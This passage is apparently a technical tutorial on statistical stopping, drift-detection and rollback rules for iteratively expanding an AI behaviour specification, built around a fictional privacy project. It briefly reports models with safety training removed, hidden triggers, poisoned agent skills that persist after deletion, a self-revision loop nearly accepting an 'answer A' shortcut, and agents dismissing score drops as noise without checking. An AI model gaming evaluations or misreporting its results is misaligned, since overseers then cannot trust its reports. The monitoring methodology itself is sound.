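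2. After each round, have reviewers read 50 of the new examples and count those that settle a question the specification had left open. Stop if the count is less than a tenth of round 1's for two rounds in a row.
3. Stop after testing ten versions on the anchors, or earlier if a planted fault that used to set off the alarm no longer does.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests that reuse the same anchors aren't independent, because an anchor that failed once will probably fail again. The chance is then lower than 40% but can still be well above 5%.

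The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. The invented project did this when it set its threshold at 0.017 for three rounds. The method works even if the tests are related, but you have to know in advance how many rounds there will be. If the project had planned ten, the threshold would have been 0.005, and the losses in round 3 (*p* = 0.013) would not have set off the alarm.

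A project that doesn't know how many rounds it will run can spend the 5% unevenly. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a schedule for AI systems that keep modifying themselves:

level for test *k* = 0.05 ÷ (*k* × (*k* + 1))

The levels are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.05. But later tests become very strict, and this schedule would also have missed the drift in round 3. A project that expects drift to build up could use 0.005, 0.015 and 0.03 instead, as long as it chose these levels before round 1.

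Wu and colleagues also count failed and interrupted attempts against the 5% budget, so restarting doesn't reset it. In one of their simulations, a system accepted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5% of 40-round runs, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change.

Cumulative-sum charts, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring factory production, add up small losses over time:

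new sum = old sum + failures in this round − allowance, or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose a project tests each round on 50 new anchors, adds the number of failures minus an allowance of five to a running sum, and stops when the sum reaches 3. The sum can't fall below 0, so a good early round doesn't offset later losses. If three rounds have 3, 6 and 9 failures, the sums are 0, 1 and 5, and the project stops after round 3. If the true failure rate stayed at 5%, a false alarm would occur after about 265 rounds on average, and one would eventually occur if the expansion went on long enough.

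### Tests by betting

Betting tests do limit that chance, however often developers look at the results. In these tests, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets that something has changed. The odds are set so that the gambler gains nothing on average if nothing has changed, which makes great wealth evidence of a change. By Ville's inequality (1939), if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20 units.

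Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use this method to check whether an update has changed a model's behaviour. They give the same prompts to the old and new versions and score each output from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by

(1 + *f*(old score) − *f*(new score)) ÷ e^ε

Here *f* is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to give higher values to the old version's scores than to the new version's. Its values stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative. If *f* gives 0.1 for the old score and −0.1 for the new one, the wealth grows by 20%, and if those values are swapped, it shrinks by 20%.

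A tolerance of ε divides each factor by e^ε. With ε = 0.05, the divisor is 1.051, so the 1.2 becomes 1.14, and small differences between the versions no longer make the wealth grow. The null hypothesis is that no network of the permitted kind can find an average difference larger than ε. Under this hypothesis, the average factor is at most (1 + ε) ÷ e^ε, which is never more than 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

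In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and saved ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect more heavily altered versions. When both sets of outputs came from the same unaltered model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

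They also show how to choose a tolerance by measuring a change that users would consider harmless. For toxicity, they used the difference made by changing the same model's sampling settings (0.0038). At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. For translation, they used the difference between a simple prompt and one with examples (0.0072). The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 samples.

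The additional tests gave less clear results on false alarms. One altered version, compared with itself, produced false alarms in 8% of runs. In the tolerance test, one model exceeded the 5% limit at two settings, with 3 false alarms in 24 runs each time. These counts are small enough to be compatible with a true rate of 5%, and Richter and colleagues could only estimate the true difference between the models. For comparison, they repeated a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch of prompts, and it raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models. Repeated testing is expected to raise the false-alarm rate, but 8.3% is only two runs in 24.

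The test was designed for models, but a project can use it almost unchanged to compare two specifications on new situations. The judge applies both specifications to each situation, and its confidence that the response is acceptable is the score. New situations are easy to add because they need no human verdicts, but the test will also respond to changes that people wanted. Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss a hidden trigger in a model, and it can likewise miss a specification change that affects only rare cases. It also applies a single tolerance to everything it measures. For separate tolerances, they suggest running separate tests and dividing the 5% among them.

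Anchors need a different version of the test. Because they have known answers, the test measures how often the specification is wrong, and each result is a pass or a failure. The project therefore doesn't need a neural network and can fix its bet in advance.

### A betting test with fresh anchors

Instead of testing every round on all 200 anchors, the invented project could divide them into four blocks of 50 and use a new block for each round. The null hypothesis is that the specification fails on at most 5% of cases like the anchors. Each failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3, and each pass multiplies it by 17/19 (about 0.895). At a failure rate of 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 17/19 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower rate, the gambler loses money on average.

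Suppose the first three blocks have 3, 6 and 9 failures.

| Round | Failures | Passes | Factor for the round | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 47 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 44 | 5.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 9 | 41 | 206 | 163 |

The wealth passes 20 in round 3, so the expansion stops there.

The factors come from betting on a failure rate of 15%, since 15 ÷ 5 = 3 and 85 ÷ 95 = 0.895. If the true rate were 15%, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 43 anchors. At a true rate of 10%, it would take about 300 anchors, which is more than the project has. Factors of 2 and 0.947, which correspond to a bet on 10%, would reduce this to about 145 anchors. The project team has to choose the bet before seeing any results, so it should decide which size of loss it most wants to catch.

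A good first round also makes later drift harder to detect, because the wealth has to recover from 0.14. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes solving this by starting a new test at each point in time and stopping when any of them raises an alarm. A bet that started in round 2 would have reached about 1,124 by the end of round 3. But with many tests running, the chance that one of them eventually raises a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%.

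The 5% guarantee also depends on fresh anchors. Suppose the project reused a single block of 50 anchors and the specification never changed. Even at a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 10% chance that five or more of the anchors fail. The same anchors would then fail in every round, and the test would count them as new evidence each time. This would multiply the wealth by at least 1.6 per round and cause a false alarm by round 7.

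Fresh blocks provide only 50 anchors per round instead of 200, including about five on public directories, and none are left after round 4. The project's main design compares all 200 with round 0, so an anchor that failed from the start doesn't count as a loss. The main design is probably the better use of 200 anchors for a short expansion with few retries. Fresh blocks make more sense if reviewers can keep supplying verified cases.

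### Why a lack of significant drift is not enough

After round 2 of the betting test, the wealth was only 0.79, far too low to raise an alarm. Yet nine of 100 anchors had failed, which is consistent with an average failure rate of up to about 15%. A test for drift assumes there is none until the data show otherwise, so a specification passes more easily when the project has less data.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this kind of rule with a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the new version:

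- no detected harm: observed change + 1.645 × standard error ≥ −tolerance
- non-inferiority: observed change − 1.645 × standard error ≥ −tolerance

The two rules differ only in the sign in the middle. In their example, an update makes a model 20 points worse, the tolerance is five points and the standard error is ten points. The first rule accepts the update 56% of the time, and the second accepts it 0.08% of the time.

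Checking more groups of cases can worsen the first rule, which accepts an update unless a test detects harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update whose harm slightly exceeded the tolerance in one of 32 groups. The first rule accepted it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 92.7% when there was only one group, because correcting for 32 tests made harm even harder to detect. The non-inferiority test accepted it in 2.6% of trials, and a third rule, which compared the observed change with the tolerance, accepted it in 41%.

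That third rule is common in practice. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that trains on its own problems, lets accuracy fall by at most two points on a frozen set of general tasks and five points on the tests from each earlier release. It is good that these limits are clear and fixed in advance, but they apply to measured scores, so a model whose true accuracy has fallen further can still pass by chance.

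*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether updates to five models that grade essays had left their agreement with human graders unchanged. None of the updates passed a test for equivalence. In four cases, agreement had clearly changed. The fifth, between two Llama versions, was inconclusive because the estimated change was compatible with zero but too uncertain to count as equivalent.

The invented project can apply the non-inferiority test to its main results. If *L* anchors are lost and *G* are gained out of *n*, the standard error of the change is approximately

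√(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

| Round | Lost | Gained | Change in agreement | Loss could be as large as | *p* in the test for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | −2.0 points | 4.3 points | 0.29 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | −5.0 points | 8.0 points | 0.013 |

With a tolerance of five points, rounds 1 and 2 pass and the project stops after round 3. It would stop after round 2 with a tolerance of three points, even though the drift test was not significant for that round. Each round has to be compared with round 0 so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

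The project doesn't have to divide the 5% among the rounds here, because the error it wants to avoid is accepting a bad round. If it stops at the first failed test, it can accept a bad round only if it accepts the first bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a list of versions fixed before testing. In an expansion, each round depends on earlier results, so the argument strictly holds only with fresh anchors.

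Certifying that losses are small takes a lot of data. If the project applied the five-point tolerance to the 100 acceptable anchors alone, it could allow only two losses with no gains. It lost three in round 1, so it would have had to stop there. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with real images of handwritten digits, where their procedure kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to certify a new one. A project that wants a separate guarantee for each verdict therefore needs more anchors or a wider tolerance. If it repairs a failed round, it also needs new anchors to certify the repaired version.

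### When new rounds add little

Anchor scores are a poor guide to whether an expansion is still useful. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that when a score has a fixed maximum, total future gains can't exceed the distance to it, so the average gain per round must shrink towards zero as the rounds continue. The invented project starts with 190 of 200 anchors right, so it can gain at most ten, even though its new examples may cover many situations that no anchor tests.

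The project's second rule therefore counts useful new examples instead. It is modelled on *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), which measures how much of each round's training data a model could not already have learned from the previous round. Training stops when this amount stays below 10% of its first value for two rounds in a row. In the experiments, the measure peaked one round before accuracy did.

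If reviewers find 25 useful examples among the 50 they read in round 1, the project stops after two consecutive rounds in which a sample of 50 contains at most two. Requiring two rounds guards against an unlucky sample. If 10% of the new examples were still useful, one sample would contain two or fewer 11% of the time, but two in a row would do so about 1% of the time. The specification may still be wrong when new material runs out, because an expansion can also settle on its filter's errors.

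Evidence from repeated revision suggests that most gains come early but some important ones come late. Liu and colleagues had models revise agents' instructions for up to ten rounds and recorded 55 new best validation scores, 38 of them in rounds 1 to 4. About 23% of the candidates in those rounds set a new best, compared with 8% of the 221 later ones. Yet six of the 11 revised versions they finally selected first appeared in rounds 6 to 9. With GPT-5.5 on a question-answering task, the score reached 81% in round 1, stayed there through round 8 and rose to 82% in round 9. Stopping after two rounds without progress would have missed that gain, though it was only two more questions out of 200.

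*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) uses a betting test to decide when revising such a system is no longer worthwhile. The test compares each proposed revision with the current version on every validation item. A new bet starts in every round, and its wealth grows when revisions improve accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The process stops when any bet's wealth reaches 20.

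On one question-answering task, this rule stopped the process after four rounds instead of 40 and used 91.6% fewer tokens. The version it selected scored 82.4% on new questions, compared with 82.0% for the full run. On spreadsheet tasks, the rule never stopped the process because the validation score kept rising, from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds. On a set of mathematics questions, it stopped the process in round 8. Without the rule, the process would have accepted a revision in round 16 that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" happened to be the correct answer unusually often.

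The guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit. If revisions remain worthwhile, the rule runs for at least 20 rounds on average before stopping by mistake, so a mistaken stop is quite possible in a run of 40. Yin and colleagues also reuse the same validation items every round, while their proof assumes that results on different items are independent given the earlier results. The rule would need a further change for a growing specification, because it measures improvement on existing cases and not the value of covering new ones.

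Repeated checks for errors give similarly uneven results. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude models audit 7,152 lines of instructions for a system of seven agents, fixing the defects after each round. Nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. In the most serious defect, found in round 8, one agent wrote a field called "priority_score" while the next agent looked for "fix_priority". Stopping after round 6, which found only one defect, would have missed it.

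Part of this pattern came from changes in the audits. In the first two rounds, the auditors checked one file at a time, and they didn't read all eight together until round 6. Calboreanu therefore recommends using the full procedure from the start and stopping only after two clean rounds in a row. Two clean rounds still don't prove that no defects remain. In a test with five planted defects, Claude missed one defect in one of three runs, so a second run would probably have caught it. Grok missed a different defect in all three runs, so repeating the audit with Grok would not have helped. Two clean rounds are stronger evidence if they use different models.

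A fall in quality can also be temporary. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) improve grading rubrics by adding criteria and then removing misleading ones. They rank responses from eight models using the generated rubric and an expert-written one, and measure how well the two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). For a question about a friend with a severe peanut allergy, agreement fell from 0.61 to 0.42 when a model added criteria, then rose to 0.93 after the misleading ones were removed. A developer who stopped at the first fall would have kept a much worse rubric.

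A single question with eight responses is weak evidence, but the second round on a set of professional tasks followed the same pattern. Agreement fell from 0.41 to 0.37 after the additions and rose to 0.42 after the pruning, although with only 28 tasks these differences are within the noise. Both dips came in the middle of a round, which is a reason to test after the filter has finished. They do not justify ignoring a loss that remains at that point.

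### When the anchors no longer distinguish good rounds from bad

An expansion may still be improving after the project can no longer detect the improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that a system can reach a ceiling above which a cautious test can't confirm further improvement. To pass the test, a gain must cover both the measurement error and the largest loss the test permits on old tasks, and near the maximum score there isn't enough room for such a gain. Measuring the actual losses, instead of assuming the worst, allows the test to confirm some improvements above that ceiling.

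The invented project is already close to this limit. To show an improvement at its threshold of 0.017, a round would have to correct seven of the ten anchors that failed in round 0 without causing any passing anchor to fail. The judge may score some of those ten unreliably, so the room for improvement may be even smaller. The anchors can still detect losses, which is their main purpose, but the project shouldn't continue in the hope that they will confirm a gain.

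The anchors can also become less able to detect losses, either through repeated use or because new examples come to duplicate them. The third rule limits repeated use by allowing only ten tested versions, including rejected ones. To check whether duplication has weakened the anchors, the developers repeat the planted-fault test on a copy of the current specification after each round. If the planted rule that permits sharing anything in a public directory reversed the verdicts on all ten unacceptable directory anchors in round 0 but later reverses only three, the anchors can no longer be relied on to detect losses on that topic.

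If the anchors no longer work, the project should pause, even if the latest score is excellent, and have reviewers verify new cases. It should still save its sealed reserve for the final specification. If new cases are too expensive, it can stop expanding and use the last round it tested while the anchors still worked.

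## Returning to an earlier round

A rollback restores the specification as it stood after an earlier round. This undoes the damage only if that round was sound, and developers need good records to choose it sensibly.

### What to save

Even 1,500 generated examples fit in a small text file, so developers can save a complete copy after every round. A copy is enough to restore a round, but not to find out what went wrong or to trace what followed from a faulty example. For that, they need further records:

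| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Each example and rule, with its parents (the examples and rules in the prompt that produced it) | Finding everything that followed from a faulty entry |
| The prompts, and the versions and settings of the generating model and the judge | Checking whether one of these caused the failure |
| The filter's settings and everything it rejected | Recovering good examples that a faulty filter removed |
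| The result on every anchor in every round, kept in the sealed environment | Dating the first loss |
| Everything built from each round, such as search indexes, copies and trained models | Updating or withdrawing it after a rollback |

*MemShift* (2026) examines the memory of AI agents, meaning the notes that agents write for their own later use. It says that a note derived from other information needs a record of the versions of its sources, the version of the definition it relied on, and the model that wrote it. None of the three memory formats it compares records the version of the definition. In the invented project, reviewers might decide after round 1 that a work email address is not personal information. They would then need to find every example written under the old definition.

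Nobody can tell exactly which examples in a prompt influenced the output, so *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counts everything the model saw as a parent of that output. Adding this rule to an existing memory system took about 140 lines of code. The rule counts too many parents, but missing ones do more harm because a missing link can also hide everything further down the chain. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) dropped 1% of the recorded links and found 17.7% leakage. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that merging texts can break many links at once. If a model combines five rules into one, developers should keep the original five and list them as parents of the new rule.

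Deleted material can also survive in places nobody thought of. In the system that *Forget the Lineage* examines, deleting a memory wrote its old text to a second database. In an expansion, one likely place is the index that the novelty filter searches. If deleted examples remain there, the filter will reject good replacements as duplicates. Some consequences can't be undone. If another team has already released a model trained on the faulty round, the project can only tell that team.

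### Which round to restore

An alarm usually comes after the damage has begun, because losses have to add up before a test can distinguish them from chance. In the invented project, the alarm went off in round 3, but agreement on acceptable cases had been falling since round 1. The table compares the three rounds the project could restore, assuming each round adds 500 new examples. The last column shows how many more anchors the next round could lose and stay within the project's five-point tolerance, assuming it gains none.

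| Restored round | Correct, 100 acceptable | Correct, 100 unacceptable | Generated examples kept | Further losses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 92 | 97 | 500 | 4 |
| 2 | 89 | 97 | 1,000 | 1 |

Returning to round 2, the last round to pass, would keep half of the damage. By then, six of the 12 acceptable anchors had been lost, and refusals of whereabouts requests had risen from 20 to 45 per 100. A new round 3 built on round 2 would fail after two more losses.

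Restoring round 0 removes every error the expansion introduced. It also discards all 1,500 new examples and the corrections that made two unacceptable anchors match the reviewers' verdicts.

Round 1 keeps those corrections and a third of the examples. Its three lost anchors could be due to chance, since three losses and no gains among the acceptable anchors give a *p* of 0.25. But if the saved results show that the same three anchors, none of them marked as unstable, also failed in rounds 2 and 3, each time by a majority of five runs, the judge's random noise is an unlikely explanation. In that case, the damage began in round 1, and the project should restore that round only if it can find and remove the fault. If it can't, it should go back to round 0.

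### Finding the faulty batch

Sometimes the failed anchors point to a particular rule, and the developers can look up where it came from. If they don't, the developers can search by halving. Suppose the project generated round 1 in 16 batches, each with about 31 examples and any rules the model drafted from them, and the fault is in batch 11. The developers add some of the batches to the round 0 specification and check whether the lost anchors fail:

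| Test | Batches added to round 0 | Lost anchors | Batches still suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Pass | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12 | Fail | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–10 | Pass | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11 | Fail | 11 |

Each test halves the number of suspect batches, so four tests are enough for 16 batches and five for 32. The search should use only anchors whose failures developers may read, which leaves the unread half for testing the repair. If two of the three lost anchors are in the readable half and the judge runs five times on each per test, searching 16 batches takes 40 model calls.

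The search finds the right batch only if all four test results are correct, so noise can lead it to the wrong one. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, the search succeeds only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the 10% is the error rate of a single run, a majority vote over five runs per test raises this to about 97%. But if the judge is wrong about an anchor 40% of the time, the search succeeds only 22% of the time even with five runs per test. Developers should therefore avoid unstable anchors and finish by testing round 1 without the suspected batch.

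The search can also fail if two batches do harm only in combination. Suppose batch 3 adds a rule that work phone numbers are private, and batch 12 adds one that private details require written consent. With both rules, the judge rejects a response that gives a customer an employee's office number, but with either rule alone it accepts it. Batches 1–8 would pass, and so would 9–12, 13–14 and 15, leaving batch 16 as the only suspect, although it is harmless. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* of the same problem in AI agents that write down skills for later use, where skills that are harmless alone can lower performance together.

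Adding batches cumulatively solves this problem. The anchors pass with batches 1–8, fail with 1–12, and pass with 1–10 and 1–11, so batch 12 completes the harmful combination. A second search, with batch 12 always included, finds batch 3 in at most four more tests. This method works as long as no later batch hides the fault, for example by adding an exception. If two batches each cause the same failure, the anchors will still fail after the developers remove one batch, and the developers will have to search again.

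### Removing part of a round

Suppose batch 11 turns out to contain ten examples that treat ordinary facts about people as confidential. The model used these to draft a rule that medical details require written consent, and rounds 2 and 3 widened it to cover every disclosure.

Deleting only the ten examples and the original rule would leave whatever later rounds learned from them, just as filtering the finished word lists could not undo the drift there. Shang and colleagues measured this effect in an agent that solved tasks on a computer's command line and wrote new skills after each round. Its success rate peaked in round 3 and by round 5 was only two points above its round 1 level. Removing the skills they had identified as harmful recovered 17% of the loss. Shang and colleagues attribute the low recovery to later skills, which the agent had written with the harmful ones in view. The 17%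 is a rough figure because no task set had more than 50 tasks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which 80% of attacks that worked through an agent's skills persisted after the original poisoned records were deleted.

The alternative is to remove the descendants too, but their number grows quickly. Suppose each prompt contains eight examples drawn at random from the pool. If the pool has 600 examples after round 1 and ten are faulty, about 13% of round 2 prompts contain at least one faulty example (1 − (590/600)⁸), so about 63 of that round's 500 examples are descendants. In round 3, about 42% of prompts contain a faulty example or a descendant, which adds about 211 more descendants. The ten faulty examples and their descendants then make up about 284 of the 1,500 examples generated in the three rounds.

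If each prompt instead contained six seeds and two generated examples, as in *Self-Instruct*, the total would be only about 59. So a quota of seeds makes an expansion easier to repair as well as less likely to drift. But if every prompt also includes the current rules, everything in rounds 2 and 3 descends from the consent rule. Removing all descendants is then the same as restoring round 1 and deleting batch 11 from it.

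Many descendants will be correct, because a model can see a bad example without copying its mistake. Developers can therefore set the descendants aside and check or regenerate them instead of deleting them all. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), which tests what agents retain after a deletion, includes a procedure that withdraws every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilds it from the remaining sources. *MEMOREPAIR* also withholds the rebuilt versions until they pass validation. If two of the six examples behind a rule were faulty, developers could likewise withdraw the rule, redraft it from the other four, and validate it before using it again. Neither procedure can find a descendant whose parents nobody recorded, a limitation that *MemTX* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

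For the invented project, the best option is to restore round 1 without batch 11. This keeps about 470 new examples and requires no tracing, because no later round had yet sampled from the batch, but it loses the good material in rounds 2 and 3. There was a similar loss when the regression gate in Asgari and colleagues' experiment restored the starting checklists. Removing descendants makes more sense when the fault lies in a few examples that appeared in few prompts, or when reviewers have put a lot of work into the later rounds.

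Shang and colleagues argue for preventing the problem by hiding each new skill from the agent until it passes its tests. With this safeguard, the agent improved in every round and finished ten points above the best round without it. The invented project already tests each round before the next one samples from it, but rounds 1 and 2 passed those tests, so screening reduces the need for rollbacks without removing it.

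### Trying again

After a rollback, developers need to know why the fault arose. Perhaps most examples in the prompt for batch 11 involved medical records, and the model applied the standard for those records to all other requests. The developers could then draw examples evenly from all types of request, or have the filter reject any rule that contradicts an acceptable seed from the generation set. If they rerun the round with the same settings, the fault is likely to return, and if it doesn't, they won't know whether that was due to chance.

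It also helps to write down in advance what would count as failure. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, a model that proposed a change to an agent's software had to state the condition under which the change should be undone. Fixed rules also applied, such as rejecting any change that lowered the average score by more than 0.02. The invented project could decide to withdraw its new sampling method if more than 30 of 100 whereabouts requests still lead to refusals in the new round 2, provided the mix of requests is similar.

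Repeating a round until it passes is a form of selection, so retries count towards the ten tests the project allows itself. The three original rounds, the repaired round 1 and new rounds 2 and 3 take up six of them. Tian and colleagues give a limit for how much noisy measurements alone can inflate the score of the best version:

average overestimate of the best version ≤ *s* × √(2 ln *K*)

Here *K* is the number of versions and *s* measures the noise in each score. With a single run per version, *s* was 0.023, so the best of 10 to 30 versions could score too high by as much as 0.05 to 0.06 on average. That is more than the 0.035 the project treated as a real difference. Four runs per version halved this limit to between 0.025 and 0.030. Even with more runs, the project needs new anchors to certify a repaired round.

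Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TimeEvo*, allow only one repair. Their agent answers questions about data such as sensor readings and writes its own analysis tools. When they had an agent revise its answers without a gate, it fixed 49 and broke 56, yet the overall score moved by less than a point. *TimeEvo* therefore compares the old and new sets of tools on the same questions and counts both kinds of change. The new set passes if

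fixed − broken > 1.96 × √(fixed + broken)

In single-round runs, a looser rule also accepts a set of tools if it breaks no more than 10% of answers and has a net gain of at least three questions or 2% of the total, whichever is larger. When a set fails, the system removes every tool that broke answers without fixing any, or broke at least three more than it fixed, along with any tools that depend on a removed tool. It then retests the set once. If the set fails again, the whole round is void.

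Of 30 runs, 22 passed immediately, seven passed after this pruning and one ended in a rollback. The gate's contribution is less clear. On one task, a run without it finished 1.25 points below its starting accuracy, while the full system gained 16.25 points. But the two runs had produced different tools, so the gate can't explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues accepted four sets without a gate, two of which would have failed the gate's first test. One of these two lowered accuracy on new questions by 1.25 points, and the other raised it by 3.25.

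### Missed and needless rollbacks

Saved versions are useful only if somebody restores them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, had nine models revise the software around an AI agent up to 20 times. The system saved every version, and the instructions told the models to restore the best one before finishing. Huang and colleagues examined three of the lower-scoring models in detail:

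| Model | Best score in development | Score of the version it submitted | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 (version 13) | 45.9 (version 13) | 38.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 (version 10) | 45.4 (version 18) | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 (version 3) | 42.6 (version 15) | 39.1 |

Kimi tried seven more versions after its best one, found no improvement and returned to the best one. Qwen introduced a bug in version 15 that crashed 159 of 160 tasks, and its repairs never restored the earlier score. It attributed most of the remaining gap to noise without using its two remaining test runs to check. Noise was an unlikely explanation because three tests of version 10's code had all scored at least 47.5. DeepSeek called its best score an outlier without testing that version again.

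Even so, Kimi did worst of the three on new tasks. Huang and colleagues did not run the abandoned versions on those tasks, so we don't know how much restoring them would have helped. The best score in development is also partly luck, so developers should rerun both versions before deciding, and prefer the older one if it still scores higher.

The opposite mistake is to roll back because of noise. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a gate that rejected any revision with a lower success rate than the current agent on 20 validation tasks. As a control, they put an agent that never changed through the same gate. On a set of office tasks, the gate triggered a rollback in 10 of 15 decisions. In one of them, the agent's success rate had fallen from 55% to 30% between two runs. On a separate set of 40 tasks, one version scored 20% on one run and 42.5% on a later one,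 even at a temperature of zero.

The gate also did not prevent every decline. In one coding run, two revisions passed the gate, and the agent finished 22.5 points below its starting score. The unchanged agent's score fell by ten points in the matching run, so the revisions may account for up to 12.5 points of the decline. The unchanged agent's scores varied by at least that much.

*Evo-Bench*, *TimeEvo* and *Trace Evolution Bench* all revise agent software rather than examples of behaviour, and most of their tasks have more clear-cut answers than a question about somebody's home address. But the control in *Trace Evolution Bench* is easy to copy. Before round 1, the invented project can submit its unchanged round 0 specification to its gate several times. If the gate ever rejects it, the project needs more runs per anchor or a wider tolerance.
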